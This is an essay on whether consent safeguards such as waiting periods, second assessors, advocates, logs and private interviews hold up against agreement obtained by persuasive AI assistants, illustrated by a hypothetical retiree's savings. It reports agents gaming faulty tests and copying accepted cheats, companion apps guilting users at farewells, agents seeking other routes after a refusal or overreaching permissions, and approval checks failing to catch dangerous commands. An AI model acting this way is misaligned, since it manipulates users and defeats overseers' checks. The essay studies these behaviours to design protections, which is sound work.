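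### From a changed opinion to a costly agreement

A person can change an opinion on a survey without consequence, so it matters whether AI systems can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The systems that changed opinions most were not the ones that obtained the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still increased the share who did.

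The AI systems mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. The second result is more worrying for consent, because it suggests that a conversation can move people from sympathy to action without changing their opinions. A brother who has sometimes thought of giving a kidney can then truthfully say that the idea was his, and he may hold to it for months. Requiring a second request or asking who first suggested the donation might not reveal the influence.

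AI systems can also persuade people to give away small sums of money. In the last of the 2026 experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and an AI system raised it by 21 pence. Four and a half months after these gifts were made, the researchers offered a new bonus and could not detect any effect of the earlier conversation.

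The persuasion experiments and medical trials provide good evidence that AI systems can obtain agreement to small requests, but almost none about how often they could obtain agreement to something irreversible, such as donating a kidney. The experiments tested only petitions, e-books and small gifts, and the trials did not test whether a chatbot could increase the number of patients who agreed to surgery. People may think much harder about surgery, or ask a doctor or a friend, which would weaken the effects seen in the experiments. But they may also rely more on a knowledgeable adviser when a decision is difficult and frightening.

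The experiments also paired people with an unfamiliar AI system for only a few minutes, so they could not test the effect of an existing relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that messages within such a relationship can be unusually effective, and Allen and colleagues cite emerging evidence that people can form meaningful relationships with AI systems over time. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may find its requests harder to refuse, much as a patient may find it hard to disappoint a relative.

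### AI systems as assessors

If AI systems obtain agreement from large numbers of people, institutions may want other AI systems to check it. An AI assessor would not get tired or feel awkward about asking a husband to leave, but it might give way under pressure. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o made a correct clinical decision and then faced the same objection for ten turns, with no new information. Plain disagreement made it change its answer most often, in 22.7% of cases, though usually only briefly. When the objection named a particular wrong answer, GPT-4o changed less often but tended to stay with the new answer. The first change typically came after four to six rounds, which a determined relative could type in a few minutes. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

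Adding a second AI assessor helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In one experiment, agents working alone cheated this way 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

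As a rough illustration, suppose a first AI assessor takes a forbidden shortcut in 7% of cases and a second then reads its accepted report. At Vaid's rates, both would take the shortcut in about 6.6% of cases, so the second assessor would add very little protection. If they acted independently, each with a 7% rate, both would take it in 0.5% of cases.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat was on the record as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning, so an objection may be less effective if it comes after an approval.

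Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A model from another developer might therefore make a more independent second assessor, though Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of these agents were writing code, and the cheating spread because they could see each other's work. Two models that assessed the same person separately could still make the same mistake, perhaps because they had learned from similar text, but these experiments did not test for that.

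## Applying the tests to agreement obtained by an AI system

Legislators and hospitals designed their checks for influence by people, who get tired and can leave the room. An AI assistant on a phone may be with the user during both the waiting period and the private interview. But the company that runs it can switch it off for an hour or a month, which is impossible with a relative. No one appears to have published a test of these checks on agreement obtained by an AI system. Researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind the checks, but the case for any particular change to them still rests on argument.

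### Waiting while the conversations continue

A waiting period helps if the influence fades and nobody renews it. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no fading over two weeks. About 50 people talked to a neutral chatbot and to one that argued for particular moral judgements. On an index of how far people moved towards those judgements, the gap between the two chatbots was 0.107 straight afterwards and 0.128 two weeks later. The sample is small, and the increase could easily be due to chance.

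Continued contact is probably the bigger problem. If the effect in the political experiments faded steadily, about a fifth of it was gone after a week. A weekly conversation that restored that fifth would cancel the benefit of waiting.

Banks deal with this in fraud cases. Santander UK has a team for customers who seem to be under a fraudster's influence, and some need its help for weeks or months, according to The Independent's *Team breaking scams ‘spell’ stops £3.5m going to criminals* (2025). Some customers begin to doubt the fraudster's story after they have had time to think. Others change their phone number because the fraudster keeps trying to win them back. Without a comparison group, the £3.5 million kept from criminals does not show how much the waiting contributed.

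An AI company can stop its assistant from discussing a decision until the waiting period ends, whereas a bank cannot stop a fraudster from calling. The block would not prevent all influence, because an assistant barred from mentioning savings could still remark on how tired the user sounds after dealing with her bank. Suspending the assistant would be safer, but hard on someone who relies on it for everything else.

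### Second assessors and advocates

A second assessor is most useful when they catch the cases the first one misses. Anthropic measured this overlap for a different kind of check in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its programming tool asks users to approve commands before running them. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced the command in one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Of these dangerous commands, the testers refused 143 and an automated check blocked 937.

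The testers and the automated check both missed 110 commands. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed about 100, so the correlation was only about 0.09. Yet the testers caught just six commands that the automated check allowed. A second assessor who rarely notices problems adds little, even if his errors are independent of the first assessor's. Someone assessing a single agreement may be far more attentive than a tester clicking through dozens of requests, but that needs testing too.

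Two AI assessors from different developers may still share errors. Salvi and colleagues used models from five developers to promote books and found no significant differences in their effectiveness. The study tested persuasion rather than assessment, but it is a reason to measure how much the assessors' errors overlap instead of assuming that models from different developers err independently. The second assessor should also read the original conversation and question the user directly.

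An advocate's pay and loyalties must not depend on the person's answer. An AI assistant that advises a user on whether to accept its own company's offer fails this test. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that advertisers, platform operators and developers can all shape an AI agent through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives. In its example, an agent tells someone to stand up, and the wording is the same whether the advice protects the person's health or mainly satisfies an insurer's rules.

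The user could have an advocate who earns the same fee whether or not the user agrees. The advocate could be an AI system if its developer has nothing to gain from the agreement. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims and having independent auditors inspect the instructions that companies give their models. Nobody has shown that a separately paid AI advocate would help people refuse, and the evidence for human donor advocates is not much better.

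### An interview with a phone in the room

Fraudsters already get around private interviews. ANZ's *Would I lie to you?* (2026) describes customers of the Australian bank who walk into a branch wearing headphones, or with a phone in a pocket, while someone tells them what to say. Others have rehearsed their answers. In DBS's *A scammer coached his victim through a call with me*, an employee of the bank refused to release a customer's account and urged him to go to the police. Only the customer's police report revealed that a fraudster had been telling him what to say during their call.

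These cases show that an interviewer can speak to someone alone and still hear answers that another person supplied. They involve human fraudsters, so they are not evidence that AI assistants coach people in this way. However, an assistant could coach thousands of people at once, while a fraudster can coach only a few.

The interviewer can prevent live coaching by meeting the person face to face, with phones and earpieces in another room, or by having the company suspend the assistant during the interview. If the person needs an AI system to hear, read or translate, the interviewer should lend them a different one, for the same reason that a relative should not interpret. The person may still have rehearsed answers with the assistant beforehand. Asking them for the best argument against the decision, or what they would do if the offer disappeared, may draw out an unrehearsed answer.

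### When a no has a price

An AI assistant may make refusing unpleasant, even though a user who says no to it does not face years of blame from her family. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited popular apps that offer friendship or romance, with GPT-4o playing the user. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something it had yet to tell them. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies like these increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger or curiosity, not enjoyment. A company could use the same tactics on someone trying to cancel an agreement, which would matter more than keeping someone in a chat.

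A refusal may also fail to stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. If a user refuses access to one account, the agent might later ask for access to another.

She should therefore be able to refuse or cancel through the bank, without having to tell the assistant. If she does, the company should not raise its price, withdraw other features or repeat the request soon after. The bank could also offer a version of the medical excuse by telling the assistant only that the account is unavailable.

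### Reading how the agreement came about

A company can log every conversation its assistant has, which is an advantage over medicine. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) proposes such logs wherever there is a risk of manipulation, with human review in sensitive settings. A reviewer could see who first raised the idea, how often the assistant returned to it and what happened when the user hesitated.

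It is less clear what a reviewer should count as undue influence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Counting manipulative phrases is unlikely to be enough. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

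The transcripts from Salvi and colleagues suggest that a better sign is how the chatbot describes the options it is not promoting. Choosing a sponsored book was most strongly associated with the chatbot loading the other books with caveats or describing them flatly. The researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. But comparing what an assistant wrote about each option would reveal neglect that is not visible in any single sentence.

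Letting a stranger read a personal assistant's log reduces the user's privacy, since the log may contain her illnesses, debts and quarrels. A user who expects this may stop confiding her doubts. Researchers have run into the same problem. Ethics-board restrictions prevented De Freitas and colleagues from sharing their chatbot transcripts, and Anthropic examined real coding sessions only from users who had opted in to such use of their data.

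A reviewer could read only the conversations about the agreement, with the user's permission, and delete them after the decision. But this limited review could miss some of the AI system's influence, which may have built up over months of conversations about loneliness.

### Lasting authority over a user's savings

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, a retired teacher with £80,000 in savings, talks to her AI assistant every evening. It suggests that she let it manage the money permanently, without asking her about each transaction, and she agrees. The assistant's company earns a fee when money goes into a partner's investment funds.

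The case is invented but plausible. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that customers of major American banks already let personal AI agents, which the banks have not vetted, into their accounts, often by sharing their passwords.

Advice from an AI system can also change how people divide their savings, at least hypothetically. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each of them either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final choices. At that rate, if one version of Ruth's assistant recommended 40 percentage points more in shares than another, she would put about 15 points more into them.

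Ruth's bank could adopt safeguards from the lasting power of attorney, which lets people in England and Wales authorise someone to manage their affairs. Under the Office of the Public Guardian's *Make and register your lasting power of attorney*, an impartial "certificate provider" confirms that the person understands the document and is not under pressure, after speaking to them privately if possible. The person can name up to five people who will be notified and may object. Registration takes at least four weeks, and the person can cancel at any time while they have capacity.

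This procedure can become a formality. In one case, the certificate provider asked a woman by phone whether she was happy about the document, probably with somebody else in the room, and judged from her cheerful voice that she was under no pressure (3PB's *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update*). The woman believed that all three of her children would make decisions for her, but the document named only her daughter (Burges Salmon's *LPAs and the duties of a certificate provider*). In 2023 a judge confirmed that certificate providers must form a real opinion on whether the person understands the document and is under pressure, and that a court may check whether they did (Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs*).

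On the day Ruth agreed, the bank would only start the wait and ask the company to block the subject. During the next four weeks, she would see an advocate and an interviewer, and a second assessor would examine the case separately. At the end, the bank would ask her again.

| Check | Question | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Does Ruth still agree after four weeks? | A yes that came from one persuasive evening | A lasting wish, whatever produced it |
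| Second assessor | Does someone who has read the original conversations also think she decided freely? | Mistakes by the first assessor | Mistakes that both assessors make |
| Advocate | Has she heard the case against from someone with nothing to gain? | Fees and safer options that she did not know about | Trust in the assistant that no argument affects |
| Private interview | Who suggested this, and what does she think would happen if she refused? | Fear of losing the assistant | Influence she has not noticed |
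| Log | How did the assistant describe her alternatives? | False claims, nagging and neglected options | Conversations outside the log, or persuasion that looks like good advice |
| Free withdrawal | Can she cancel through the bank and keep the assistant? | A change of mind | Losses before she changes it |

Suppose Ruth repeats her request, explains the fees correctly and says that nobody has pressured her. The log shows that the assistant raised the idea on nine evenings and dismissed her existing savings account in one line. This does not prove that she would have decided differently on her own. The advocate could spend an hour on the neglected options, and the bank could ask her again a week later.

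If she still agrees, the bank should respect her decision but limit the assistant's authority at first. It might let the assistant move up to £2,000 a month between her own accounts, bar payments to partners of the assistant's company, and end the assistant's access after a year unless she renews it. She could also name a friend to be told about large transfers, preferably one who does not expect to inherit from her. Such limits, which are impossible with a kidney donation, reduce the harm if every assessor has misjudged her.

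### Which agreements deserve half an hour

A half-hour interview for each of a million agreements would take 500,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 280 full-time staff at 1,800 hours each. A billion agreements would need about 280,000 staff. Reading logs, training and second assessments would add to both numbers.

A million interviews a year is feasible. The Office of the Public Guardian received 1,589,500 applications to register powers of attorney in the year to March 2026, and a half-hour interview for each would take about 440 staff. The Australian bank NAB already has more than 1,000 people working to break the "spell" that fraudsters cast over customers, according to The Nightly's *Big banks are now providing emotional support to their customers*.

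Later review is no substitute for checking voluntariness beforehand, because an AI agent could empty an account in seconds, long before an investigation finished. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 13,183 concerns in that year, mostly about how people use powers of attorney or court appointments, and 3,645 new investigations. Investigations took 198 working days on average, against a target of 70.

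A billion interviews would cost too much, and asking people to approve a billion things would do them little good. Users of Anthropic's programming tool approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In the test with dangerous commands, people refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Asking again can reveal doubts in medicine, but people who are asked hundreds of times a day mostly learn to click yes.

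Letting users write rules in advance has not solved this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents with such rules took 148 actions beyond what the task required, and users had approved 133 of them when the agent asked.

It would be better for an AI system to ask rarely and thoroughly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting an agent's actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The system blocks the most dangerous, allows the harmless ones and asks a person about the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists flagging irreversible actions as a form of oversight that goes beyond a simple yes or no.

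For money, a rough threshold follows from the cost of an interview, c, the fraction of agreements that involve undue influence, q, and the chance that the interview detects it, d. If a detected case saves the whole loss, an interview is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds

c/(q·d)

If an interview costs £20, undue influence affects 1% of agreements and interviewers detect 20% of those cases, the threshold is £10,000. If they detected half, it would fall to £4,000. These values are illustrative, and the formula ignores the harm of delays and wrongful refusals.

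Lasting authority should be valued at the total amount it gives access to, so Ruth's agreement counts as £80,000 even if the first transfer is £50. Banks would also have to add up related requests, because a company could otherwise split one large request into twenty small ones. Agreements about surgery or a person's home should go through the full process whatever the sum involved. If there were a billion agreements and one in a thousand qualified, the interviews would again need about 280 staff.

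### A far more persuasive system

The medical checks deal with influence from relatives and doctors of ordinary persuasive skill. A far more persuasive AI system could lead Ruth to form a wish that is stable, well explained and sincerely held. She would repeat it after four weeks, answer the advocate's objections, describe the risks accurately with her phone in another room, and have no desire to withdraw. Assessors treat all of this as evidence that a decision is free.

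Some experimental results support this. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive individual people were, including elite debaters, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the average for AI systems. Of the people who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the bookselling experiment, most people who had kept a book the chatbot promoted still kept it after learning about the promotion.

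Other results suggest that current systems have limited influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Advising is different from seeking agreement, and AI systems that tried to raise money for Save the Children did increase gifts, though only by pence.

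The strongest version of the worry is therefore still an argument about future systems. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) uses the term "hypersuasion" for influence that is overpowering yet cheap to deploy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a superintelligent system could discover methods of manipulation very different from the ones people know how to resist. Nobody has measured how the medical checks would perform against either kind of influence.

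If the same system could have made Ruth equally sure of the opposite, her certainty is better evidence of the system's instructions than of what she wants. That is a reason to doubt the argument that a wish she holds steadily, understands and endorses is her own wherever it came from, even though people get many of their deepest convictions from parents and teachers. A bank could test how much her certainty depends on the system by having an equally capable one argue for leaving the savings alone. If Ruth changed her mind, her first yes would be poor evidence of what she wanted. The experiment by Choi and colleagues measured a similar dependence across a group, but no one has tried the method as a safeguard for individuals. It could also confuse her, or fail if both systems favored the same outcome.

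Waiting, private interviews and a second assessor who only talked to Ruth would all fail under the objection, because they rely on signs that the system could produce. A reviewer could still learn from the log who raised the idea and how often, but she might not recognise a new method of persuasion or might find it convincing herself. Making pay independent of the answer would still reduce a company's motive to seek a yes, but not the motive of a system with its own aims.

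Limits that do not depend on Ruth's state of mind would hold up best. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such limits for personal data, along with periodic renewal of consent, because some duties should apply regardless of what a person has agreed to. For savings, the limits could include a monthly cap, a ban on payments to the company's partners, and a rule that an assistant may never be the first to suggest that it be given lasting authority. The limits would have to be outside the assistant's control, and officials would have to resist its arguments for relaxing them.

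These limits would wrongly block some agreements that people made freely. Ruth may really want to hand over everything for good, and a yearly renewal would be a nuisance to her, though not a disaster. People can't try out an irreversible agreement before committing to it. If a system could produce a convincing wish to donate a kidney, the hospital's only reliable protection would be to keep that system out of the decision from the start, and by the time a donor reached the hospital, it might be too late to do that.
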